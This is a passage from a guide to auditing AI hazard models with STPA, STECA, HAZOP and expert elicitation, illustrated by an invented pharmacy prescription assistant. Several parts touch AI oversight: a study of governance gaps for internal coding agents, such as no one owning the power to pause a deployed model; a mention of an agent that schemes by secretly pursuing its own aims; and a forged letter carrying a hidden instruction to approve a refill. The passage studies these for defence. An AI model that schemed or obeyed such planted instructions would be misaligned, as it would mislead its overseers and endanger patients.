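The assistant also passes requests to the pharmacist. These requests are information rather than control actions, because the assistant has no authority over the pharmacist. Beginners often confuse the two, but the handbook describes this mistake as fairly harmless, since the analyst examines missing and late information in the fourth step anyway.

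The table shows a weakness. The developer's rule determines how many requests reach the pharmacist, but the developer never learns how long the pharmacist spends on each one. The managers see waiting times, which improve when pharmacists rush.

In the third step, the auditor finds the four unsafe ways to use a hold. One of them, holding a refill that the patient needs that day, does not lead to the only hazard the developer listed. The handbook treats such a mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing, so the auditor should ask the developer about patients left without medicine. The other three can lead to the listed hazard. The rest of this example follows the last one, in which the pharmacist ends the hold before reading the full record.

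For the fourth step, Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal procedure, partly to help new analysts who get stuck. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise it as four questions about how a hazard could arise. Applied to the pharmacist, the questions lead to scenarios like these:

- **The controller has correct feedback but acts unsafely.** The full record is on the screen, but the pharmacist has too many requests to read it.
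- **The controller acts unsafely because its feedback is wrong or late.** The record does not yet show a drug that a hospital prescribed yesterday.
- **The controller acts correctly, but the instruction does not get through.** The pharmacist refuses the refill, but the message never reaches the counter.
- **The instruction gets through, but the process does not respond as expected.** Staff at the counter see the refusal but hand over a bag they have already packed.

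The first scenario reveals the omission because the handbook's list of reasons a controller might ignore correct feedback includes being "busy with another task". An analyst who followed the list would have to consider the pharmacist's workload.

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests a day and passes 10 per cent of them to one pharmacist, who has five hours a day to check them. That allows three minutes per request, which is enough because reading a full record takes two. The developer then tries to be more careful by making the assistant pass on every request with any doubt about it. The share rises to 40 per cent, leaving 45 seconds per request. The pharmacist still clicks "release" or "refuse" every time, but no longer has time to read the full record.

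In this scenario, the developer weakened its only safeguard by making the assistant more cautious. Nothing has broken. The assistant follows its rule, the pharmacist handles every request, and the managers meet their targets.

### Comparing the scenario with the developer's variables

The auditor checks whether the hazard model covers this scenario by splitting the scenario into conditions and looking for each one among the developer's variables.

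| Condition in the scenario | Developer's variable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refill conflicts with another drug | Request; current drugs | Covered |
| The assistant passes the request on | Assistant's decision | Covered |
| The pharmacist reads only part of the record | Pharmacist's check | The variable is there, but the developer assumed a full reading |
| More requests arrive than the pharmacist can read | None | Workload is missing |

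The developer's hazard model includes human review but omits the pharmacist's workload, which determines whether that review works. In the developer's causal model, the pharmacist's check depends only on the assistant's decision, the request and the patient's details. If these show a conflict, the pharmacist always refuses, however long the queue, so nobody using this model could conclude that overwork caused an injury. An auditor with a simple checklist would probably have approved the hazard model because it includes human review.

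The corrected model needs a variable n, the number of requests passed on each day, with an arrow into the pharmacist's check. The pharmacist has 300/n minutes for each request. A full reading takes two minutes, so the developer can rely on the check only if 300/n ≥ 2, which means n ≤ 150. With 1,000 requests a day, the assistant can pass on at most 15 per cent.

The auditor then has to find out whether the developer left workload out deliberately. A contract that limits each pharmacist to 150 requests a day would show that someone had considered the problem, even if workload is missing from the hazard model. If there is no such record, the auditor counts workload as an omission.

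The omission may still have been reasonable. STPA is a worst-case method. The analyst lists unsafe control actions even where safeguards exist, and does not estimate how likely they are. Any thorough analysis will therefore include scenarios that a careful developer could ignore. To show that this scenario deserved attention, the auditor needs evidence from outside the STPA analysis, such as the pharmacy's staffing plan or records of how long checks took before the release. Here the arithmetic was simple enough for the developer to do in advance.

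STPA also suggests what the developer could have done. An auditor can restate a hazard or an unsafe control action as a constraint that forbids it, such as "the pharmacist must not end a hold before reading the full record". A second constraint covers what happens if the first one fails. For example, if the queue grows beyond 150 requests, the pharmacy must bring in another pharmacist or delay the refills. These precautions help the auditor judge the burden of preventing the harm under the Hand formula.

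### Reading published documents with STECA

An outside auditor often can't see staffing plans or internal diagrams. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a related method that needs only a description of how a system is supposed to work. Cody Fleming introduced it in a 2015 MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*. The thesis explains how to find hazards in a concept of operations, which planners write to describe a future system before engineers design it. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) applies the same approach to air traffic control. *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming, 2015) adds the aim of finding undocumented assumptions, which makes the method useful for an audit.

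The analyst reads the document for three things: whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether controllers coordinate with each other. Suppose the pharmacy developer's website says only that "a pharmacist reviews every doubtful request". The auditor would ask these questions:

- **Complete loop:** what information does the pharmacist see, and does anyone check the pharmacist's decisions afterwards?
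- **Responsibility:** who makes sure that the pharmacist has enough time?
- **Coordination:** who tells the pharmacy's managers when the developer changes the rule for passing requests on?

The website answers none of them, so the auditor could reach the workload problem without any internal documents.

In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues used STECA to examine how AI companies govern the coding agents their own staff use. These companies don't publish a concept of operations, so the researchers wrote one for a generic company, based on published safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and laws such as California's SB 53. They turned it into a table of 21 rows, each listing a controller, a control action, the controlled process and the feedback. Where the documents didn't mention something the arrangement needed, the researchers marked it as absent instead of guessing.

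They found about 50 points at which the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed about day-to-day monitoring and technical restrictions, but much thinner on who sets policy and coordinates decisions. Four duties had no named owner:

- deciding which sensitive resources the AI model may use, and keeping that policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
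- pausing or restricting the model if people lose confidence in it
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also left out who writes the rules behind several safeguards. For example, they described a system that controls access to sensitive resources, but not who decides what access it should allow. If nobody owns these rules, many small exceptions could loosen them, and nobody would be responsible for noticing.

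Another gap concerned the power to deploy a model. A senior safety officer could widen deployment by approving temporary internal use before a full audit, but the researchers found nobody with a matching power to narrow it. This finding is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because another row of their table gives the same officer scaling decisions, including whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that no document names the person who can pull back a model already in use.

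Carlucci and colleagues warn that a company may do things its public documents don't mention. For example, it may have an owner for every duty but not publish their names. The researchers combined documents from several companies, so their table does not describe any single company. Their count of gaps also depended partly on judgement, because they assumed that the company followed universal industry practices even where no document mentioned them.

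An auditor should therefore ask the developer about each gap. If the company can name the person who is allowed to pause the model and show what information reaches that person, the gap was only in the publication. If nobody at the company can answer, the auditor has much better evidence that the hazard model left something out.

### Earlier trials on AI systems

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with FMEA on AI systems that generate images from text. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems, and applied both methods to three stages of a product's life. The lead author did the analyses, and three co-authors commented on them. The FMEA produced failure modes, or ways a step or part could go wrong, and the STPA produced unsafe control actions.

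| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the product | 11 | 9 |

Both totals are 47, but they are a poor measure of which method is better, because the two lists contain different kinds of findings and the researchers did not try to make either one complete.

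With both methods, they noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and so make the product less useful to artists from those groups. Only STPA led them to problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send its filtering rules too late for the product team to use them. Like the pharmacist's workload, this problem is easy to miss when an analyst examines each component separately.

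The study was a proof of concept. The same person led both analyses using the same interviews, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published research but could not fully validate predictions of harms that had not happened. They also studied only one type of product, the image generators of 2023, which are very different from today's AI agents.

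Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. A developer already knows its own product, so it would struggle to argue that a basic STPA would take too much time. It would also struggle to argue that the method was obscure, at least for a recent release. Carlucci and colleagues cite several industry standards that refer to STPA, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, published one devoted to it in March 2025.

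A guide to using STPA on AI followed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the method to a tool that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and an image generator for planning films. From these cases they developed PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps the four steps but adapts them:

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts include social losses, such as a loss of privacy, creativity or diversity, alongside injuries and poor performance.
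2. **Control structure.** Analysts allow for an AI system that changes roles. The sepsis tool is supposed to support doctors, but if a hospital makes them use it, the tool in effect controls part of their work.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** Analysts pay more attention to social circumstances, because these often determine whether an action is unsafe.
4. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts consider what happens if retraining, updates or new uses change the system faster than anyone changes the safeguards.

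The second adaptation matters for the pharmacy. If managers question every pharmacist who disagrees with the assistant, pharmacists may start to follow its suggestions automatically. The diagram would still show a person in charge, even though the assistant was making the decisions. An analyst using the last adaptation would have asked what happens to the pharmacist when the developer updates the rule for passing requests on.

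Rismani, Dobbe and Moon based the guide on their own experience of the three cases, not on a comparison with analysts who used ordinary STPA. The guide is therefore stronger evidence that STPA can work for AI than that PHASE works better than ordinary STPA.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to a published safety argument for an AI agent and found causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

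### How much depends on the analyst

The analyst's first and most influential choice is where to draw the system boundary. If the pharmacy developer draws it around the software, the pharmacist falls outside it and the analyst has little reason to study the pharmacist's workload. The handbook's test of what the designers can control supports a wider boundary here, because the developer decides how many requests reach the pharmacists, even though it doesn't employ them.

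Rismani, Shelby and colleagues warn that the choice of scope can change the results drastically. A boundary can also be too vague, as in the PHASE guide's example of "use of the demo" for an image generator, which is so broad that nobody can tell whether a particular hazard is within anyone's control. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to justify its boundary before examining the analysis, especially if a narrow boundary excludes an awkward hazard.

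Analysts who start with the same boundary can still disagree about who counts as a controller and which scenarios belong together. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same documents. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection rather than remove them. Researchers can measure the disagreement by giving several teams the same system to analyse.

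One auditor's STPA can therefore show that an analyst could have identified the pharmacist's workload as a factor, but not that every competent analyst would have. An auditor who already knows how a patient was harmed can also easily draw a diagram that includes the cause. The finding is stronger evidence if a second analyst, who has not heard about the accident, reaches the same scenario from the documents available before the release.

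STPA is also harder to apply to some AI systems than to a pharmacy. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to develop prompts for finding AI-related causes of accidents. They agree that an AI system can create risk while every component behaves as intended, but they limited their work to a simple control loop. They had not yet fully dealt with systems that contain several AI agents, modify themselves, or have no single controller. An auditor of such a system will have less guidance on how to draw its control structure.

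Finally, none of the steps includes a rule for when to stop. The *STPA Handbook* calls the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that applies only to the types. The analyst still has to think of the dangerous situations within each type, and there can be any number of them. Loss scenarios are even more open-ended, and many of the handbook's lists of causes end with "other problems" or "etc." One of Thomas's goals for the newer version of the fourth step was to give analysts a way to review whether the scenarios are complete and find gaps.

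An auditor can review a developer's STPA in a similar way. For every control action in the diagram, the developer should have an entry under each of the four types of unsafe control action, or a reason why that type does not apply. The developer should also have tried to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Blank entries in these tables are easy to find and hard to justify. But if the developer left the pharmacy's managers out of the diagram, the tables will not show that their staffing decisions are missing.

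## HAZOP: finding gaps with guide words

A Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a team works through a design one part at a time. For each part, the team states what should happen, then uses a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to think of what could happen instead. Unlike STPA, which starts from losses and traces who controls what, HAZOP starts from the intended behaviour of each part. An auditor who has a detailed description of the design can therefore use HAZOP while knowing little about the organisation around it.

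### From a phenol plant to an international standard

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, developed the method in the 1960s. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months (roughly 150 person-days) to study the design of a new phenol plant. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the study to 1964 and explains that ICI needed such a method because chemical plants were growing quickly and some of the new ones barely worked. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. In 1968 the company tried the fully developed method on a boiler plant.

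The first HAZOP course open to people outside ICI ran in 1974, shortly after an explosion at a British chemical plant known as the Flixborough disaster, and it was full. An international standard, IEC 61882, followed in 2001. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers describe the method as a cornerstone of the hazard analysis that US and European rules require for hazardous chemical processes. An AI developer could therefore hardly claim that HAZOP was obscure, though it could argue that the method does not suit AI.

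### How a session runs

1. **Divide the design into nodes.** A node is a part with one function, such as a pipe between two tanks or a step in a program.
2. **State the intention.** The team agrees on what the node should do.
3. **List the parameters.** These are the features of the node that can vary. In a chemical plant, they include flow, temperature and pressure.
4. **Combine parameters with guide words.** "Temperature" and "more" give a temperature that is too high, and "flow" and "reverse" give liquid running backwards. Each result is a deviation. A good team skips combinations that make no sense.
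5. **Record the results.** For each deviation, the team writes down possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action someone should take.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guide words adapted from the IEC standard. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the same step: pump 100 litres of a two-ingredient mixture into a rinsed tank at noon, then heat it.

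| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention happens | Nothing enters the tank |
| More | Too much of something | 120 litres enter |
| Less | Too little of something | 80 litres enter |
| As well as | The intention happens, with something added | Rust from the pipe enters too |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | One ingredient is missing |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid runs out of the tank into the pipe |
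| Other than | Something quite different happens | Acid enters instead |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Pumping starts at 11 a.m. |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Pumping starts at 1 p.m. |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | Pumping starts before the rinse ends |
| After | Too late in the sequence | Pumping starts after the heater comes on |

### Reading the patient's record

Suppose the developer of the invented prescription assistant has corrected its first omission by adding kidney function to the hazard model. The assistant now looks up the patient's kidney result before it approves a refill. One node of the new design is "read the patient's record". Its intention is to give the assistant this patient's drugs, allergies and kidney function in time to check the dose.

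| Parameter and guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney result, no | The record has no result | The patient has never had the test | The assistant cannot check the dose | It passes the request to the pharmacist |
| Current drugs, part of | The assistant reads only some of the drugs | A long list runs on to a second page | It misses a conflict | It compares the number of drugs read with the total on the record |
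| Allergies, other than | The assistant reads someone else's allergies | Two patients have the same name | It approves a drug that causes a reaction | It checks the date of birth |
| Kidney result, late | The assistant reads the result 14 months after the test | The patient missed two appointments | It approves a dose that the kidneys can no longer clear | None |

The last row shows a new omission, because the hazard model has a variable for the kidney result but none for the age of the test. Suppose the drug's label allows the full dose only if the patient's kidneys filter at least 45 millilitres a minute. The test showed 52 fourteen months ago, but the rate has since fallen by 1 a month, so it is now 52 − 14 = 38. The result could support the full dose for only 52 − 45 = 7 months after the test.

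The developer's causal model used one variable for both the recorded test result, which the assistant's decision depends on, and present kidney function, which the harm depends on. The two match only if the test is recent or the patient's condition is stable. A corrected model needs separate variables for the recorded result, the age of the test and present kidney function.

The precaution looks easy to take, since the assistant could refer to the pharmacist every request with a test result more than six months old. The developer would have to check how many extra requests this sends to the pharmacist, who may already be too busy to read full records. A drug label that already stated how often patients need the test would help show that the omission was unreasonable.

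### Parameters that nobody lists

The team found the old test only because the kidney result was already on its list of parameters. The developer's original parameters were current drugs, dose and allergies. Three parameters and eleven guide words give 33 combinations, and a team could fill in the whole table without mentioning the kidney result, the variable that mattered most.

Guide words prompt the team to consider variations in each listed parameter, but the team has to decide which parameters to list. Guiochet calls this choice highly important "because all the study relies on it". Crawley says the grid of parameters and guide words shows how well the team understands the process, and recommends that the leader read accident databases before drawing up the grid.

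An experienced team can sometimes identify what a poor list leaves out. For example, the guide word "as well as" might prompt a pharmacist to ask what else the assistant should read, and to mention kidney results. Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers involved in HAZOP's beginnings, was impressed by early attempts to automate the method. But Pasman and Rogers report that he warned that a serious hazard may depend on a condition missing from the plant diagram and known only to someone in the room. An auditor cannot assume that such a person attended and spoke up.

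The auditor should therefore check the parameter list before reading the table. Drug labels, incident records and the EU Code's list of capabilities, propensities and deployment conditions can all supply parameters. After sorting those missing from the team's list into omissions and exclusions, the auditor can check whether the team applied the guide words properly.

Auditors can also use results from other HAZOPs. In 1984 a team studying drilling on the Clyde oil platform realised that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a device that removes gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. In the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, gas blew the seal in an off-the-shelf version of the device and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley thinks the precautions from Clyde could have reduced the damage. The earlier study is good evidence that a competent team could have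 found the hazard.

A HAZOP carried out after an accident is much weaker evidence. Crawley describes an investigation into why a water tank on an offshore platform collapsed. The investigators rejected one theory after another until, during a HAZOP, a guide word led someone to realise that water trapped in a sloping vent pipe could create a vacuum. Crawley doubts that an ordinary HAZOP would have found this beforehand. The investigators knew the tank had collapsed, so they had a reason to keep looking.

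### Taking parameters from software diagrams

Software has no temperature or pressure, so a team has to find other parameters to vary. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) found that HAZOP seemed to need changes before it could be used on automated vehicles, because the standard had no guide words for their tasks.

Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, takes the parameters from diagrams engineers have already drawn. Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard notation for describing software and other systems. Guiochet uses three kinds of UML diagram, which show the tasks a system performs, the messages it exchanges with people, and the modes it can be in. The analyst applies guide words to each element of these diagrams.

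One system Guiochet studied was a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. The task "standing up" has nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient". Guiochet redefined six guide words for conditions, which gives 9 × 6 = 54 possible deviations. The guide word "no" means that the robot never checks the condition. If it never checks that it is in front of the patient, the patient may try to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and fall. If it never checks the battery, it may start lifting without enough charge and stop halfway.

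For the walker, the analyst considered 317 deviations from task conditions and 676 from messages. The final list of 16 hazards included all six that an earlier workshop of safety and robotics experts had found and ten that it had missed, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Guiochet also applied the method to two industrial robots, and each of the three studies took less than half a month of one person's time. These figures come from the laboratory that developed the method, and the workshop was only a preliminary analysis, so the comparison favours HAZOP-UML.

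An auditor can use the same approach to check a developer's parameter list. If a condition or message appears in the design diagrams but not in the HAZOP table, the developer should be able to explain why. The method does not help with anything missing from the diagrams. Guiochet gives the example of lighting, which could change how dangerous a deviation is but has no place in his diagrams or tables.

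### New guide words for machine learning

In a system that learns from data, a failure may come from how people collected or labelled the data months earlier. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the analysis into three levels. The paper illustrates the approach with an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a trained image model to find its dock.

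| Level | Node | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | Sending camera data to the image model | No data arrives | The vehicle follows an erratic path |
| Development of the model | Labelling the training images | Wrong label | The model recognises objects less accurately |
| Inside the model | Extracting features from an image | Wrong extraction | The model loses information from the image |

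Qi and colleagues call the results at the two lower levels latent hazards, because a wrong label can't hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on it. They redefined some guide words, so that "more" and "less" refer to amounts of data, and added five new ones. The pharmacy examples here are invented.

| New guide word | Meaning | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or value is wrong | Someone types a kidney result of 52 as 520 |
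| Invalid | A value or data flow is invalid, and may conflict with another component | The laboratory sends results in a format the assistant cannot read |
| Incomplete | Part of a value is missing | The record names a drug but not its strength |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | A forged letter contains a hidden instruction to approve the refill |
| Incapable | People cannot label part of the data | Pharmacists cannot tell from an old case whether approval was safe |

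The lower levels supply parameters that a study of the finished product would leave out. A team that examined only the pharmacy assistant's decisions might never discuss who labelled its training examples.

The analysis inside the model is less convincing. Many of its entries are standard advice on building neural networks, such as choosing a suitable learning rate, and lead to a hazard no more specific than "wrong outputs". Qi and colleagues accept that a developer who can deal with every hazard at the other two levels may not need this one. They also link causes across levels partly by matching guide words, but recognise that experts may choose different words for the same cause.

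Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine an extended HAZOP with fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. They use the results to turn a safety target for a whole vehicle into reliability requirements for its machine learning components. A HAZOP table alone does not provide these requirements. An auditor could check whether the developer had tested the components against them.

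### Language models and agents

HAZOP work on language models is at an earlier stage. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among risk-management strategies for systems built on language models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) come closer to applying it. They imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They consider the danger that the agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims.

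Barrett and colleagues apply adapted guide words ("no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if") to the decision to deploy the agent. In the pharmacy, "assumed" might lead an auditor to ask whether anyone had confirmed that the pharmacist reads the full record. The words are part of Barrett and colleagues' test of how well the person making the decision understands it. They have not yet given the test to anyone, so they have shown that such guide words can be written, but not that the words help people find gaps.

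Other researchers have used language models to carry out HAZOPs. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a carefully prompted model can help with the early stages of a study of a portable water system. An auditor might use a model to generate hundreds of deviations quickly, but someone would still have to judge them. Pasman and Rogers describe an earlier program for which reviewers considered only about 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios correct and useful. That program followed hand-written rules, so its results are a poor guide to how current language models would perform.

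### Which AI systems HAZOP suits

Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP for their study of how companies could lose control of internal coding agents, but "deprioritised" it, objecting that it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intention and does not account for adversaries. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues more broadly that HAZOP's assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* presents STPA as a way to fill gaps left by HAZOP and other older methods.

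Qi and colleagues, however, consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA. Chambers (2025), in slides from the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, accepts that HAZOP can miss risks specific to AI but proposes adapting it.

Part of the criticism is overstated, because a deviation can occur while every component works as designed. A team that applied "more" to the number of requests passed to the pharmacist would soon discover the workload problem. "Perturbed" also lets the team consider attackers, at least at the inputs it has listed, but it is less useful against an adversary who searches for whatever the team left out.

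The objection about intention is harder to answer, because a HAZOP team compares what might happen with what the designers intended and so can overlook harm that comes from the intention itself. Suppose the pharmacy developer had written the intention as "read the latest kidney result on the record". A result from 14 months ago may well be the latest, so a strict team would see no deviation. An auditor therefore has to question the stated intentions as well as the parameters.

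The pharmacy assistant suits HAZOP because it performs the same few steps for every request, and a pharmacist can say what each step should achieve. The image model in the underwater vehicle also has a narrow job with a recognisable right answer. Qi and colleagues have the stronger argument for systems like these.

Carlucci and colleagues are right about general-purpose agents that choose their own steps. If a company tells a coding agent to fix a fault, it has an intention for the result but not for the hundreds of actions the agent may take. The guide word "other than" would then cover nearly everything the agent could do, so the team would have nothing specific to examine. A HAZOP could still cover the fixed arrangements around the agent, such as how it accesses files, how a person approves its changes and how someone shuts it down. An auditor should use another method for the agent's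 own behaviour.

### Tired teams and unusual conditions

HAZOP meetings are long and repetitive. Pasman and Rogers recommend limiting them to half a day, because a team gets much less done in the afternoon after a morning of brainstorming. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and advises the leader to stop at once when it does, even in the middle of a node. An auditor who has the meeting minutes can check how long the sessions lasted and whether the entries became shorter towards the end.

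Much also depends on the leader. Crawley recalls that many leaders in the 1980s had only a few days' experience and simply recited combinations of parameters and guide words. A good leader encourages discussion without supplying answers, and notices when someone raises an eyebrow but says nothing. This is especially important if a junior pharmacist doubts a senior engineer's design.

In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies and found that the companies used HAZOP in widely different ways. Some recorded only the deviations that required action, while others made an entry for every guide word, even if they found no hazard. The fuller record is much more useful to an auditor because it shows which deviations the team considered and dismissed.

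The survey also found that companies dealt unevenly with start-up, shut-down and maintenance, which Rushton and colleagues consider likely to be distinctly more hazardous than normal operation. The problem goes back to HAZOP's origins, since ICI designed it for large plants running steadily. An AI product also has unusual operating conditions. The pharmacy's record system might fail, leaving the assistant with an old copy of every patient's file. When the system comes back, hundreds of delayed requests might reach the pharmacist together. A team that studied only an ordinary afternoon would miss both problems.

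Updates need the same attention. At some of the companies surveyed, the person in charge of a project decided whether a modification needed a HAZOP. Rushton and colleagues found little evidence that small modifications carry small risks. The pharmacy developer, for example, overloaded its pharmacist by changing a single rule. Chemical companies tend to repeat HAZOPs about every five years, according to Pasman and Rogers, but an AI developer may replace its model several times a year. An auditor should compare the date of the last HAZOP with the dates of later updates, and ask which nodes the developer re-examined after each update.

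## Asking experts what is missing

A HAZOP team varies only the parameters someone has listed, and an STPA analyst examines only the controllers someone has drawn. Both methods may depend on knowledge that isn't in any design document. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get that knowledge from specialists and combine their answers.

An auditor can ask specialists about the hazard model's structure or its numbers. The structure is the set of losses, causes and safeguards that belong in the model, and which of them affect which others. The numbers are the probability of each path to harm and the damage it would do. In Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, the structure determines which scenarios get a row, and the numbers go in those rows. An auditor looking for omissions needs to ask about structure first, because specialists can't estimate the probability of a scenario until someone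 has identified it.

Most formal procedures for consulting experts are designed to obtain quantitative information, according to *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement*. The paper gives interviews as an example of a technique for questions about categories. Some steps of the formal procedures are still useful for making lists of variables.

### Delphi and IDEA

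Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) names its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A typical study runs like this:

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same question and background material.
2. The experts answer separately and give their reasons.
3. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
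4. The experts answer again, and may change their minds.
5. The coordinator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, then combines them, for example by taking the median.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior pharmacist to disagree with a professor. But two experts may read a question differently and never find out, because they don't talk to each other.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group, then revise them. The coordinator combines only the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies in that range. This four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence.

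The coordinator can then average the low, best and high values across the experts, or turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and combine the distributions with equal weights. According to *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, the evidence on which works better is mixed, but averaging is simpler.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) complain in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that expert judgement is often gathered through informal and largely untested procedures, although structured procedures can improve it. They were writing about natural resources, but the same complaint could be made of the workshops and internal discussions in AI developers' safety frameworks.

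### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert's answers equal weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed, weights them by how well each expert answers calibration questions from their own field. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) explain that the analyst already knows the answers to these questions and uses each expert's results to weight their answers to the target questions, which have no known answers.

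For each question, an expert usually gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the highest. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The analyst measures the distance from that pattern:

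I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and pᵢ is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst compares 2 × N × I, where N is the number of questions, with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

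The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, compared with a flat distribution over a range wide enough to cover everyone's answers. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off, which is 0.05 in this invented example. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 100 per cent.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
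|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Calibration × information | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Weight | 66% | 34% | 0% |

For Expert B, I is about 0.099, so 2 × N × I is 3.96, which gives a calibration score of 0.27. Expert C sounded the most precise, but the truth fell outside C's range eight times out of 20 instead of the expected two. Suppose the target question is whether more than one in ten of the pharmacy's patients has weak kidneys, and Experts A, B and C put the probability at 60, 20 and 1 per cent. With weights of 0.66, 0.34 and 0, the combined answer is 0.66 × 60 + 0.34 × 20, or about 46 per cent. Equal weights would give 27 per cent.

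Experts are worth testing because many turn out to be inaccurate. In the 33 applications of the model that Colson and Cooke counted between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. They found the weighted combination more accurate and more informative than one with equal weights. But most such comparisons rely on the calibration questions, because analysts can rarely check the answers to the target questions. The method also takes a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

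### Which steps help with a list

Private first answers, anonymous feedback and a discussion to clear up misunderstandings can all be used when experts compile a list. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, researchers adapted IDEA to identify emerging issues. Participants submitted candidate issues, scored the collected list privately, discussed it and scored it again. The researchers did not seek consensus, and they kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

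Averaging the experts' answers is riskier because an auditor may be looking for a cause that only one person in the room knows about. It suits a panel that wants to identify the most important issues.

Cooke's weights can't be used directly either, because an expert who gives accurate ranges may be poor at thinking of missing causes. An auditor could test that skill by giving panellists the original design of an older system, asking what could go wrong, and comparing their lists with the accidents that later happened.

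Murray and Barrett's team did a similar test with numbers, giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. But the test had only one reviewer, and it covered wrong entries rather than missing ones, which give a reviewer nothing to object to.

### The car that would not start

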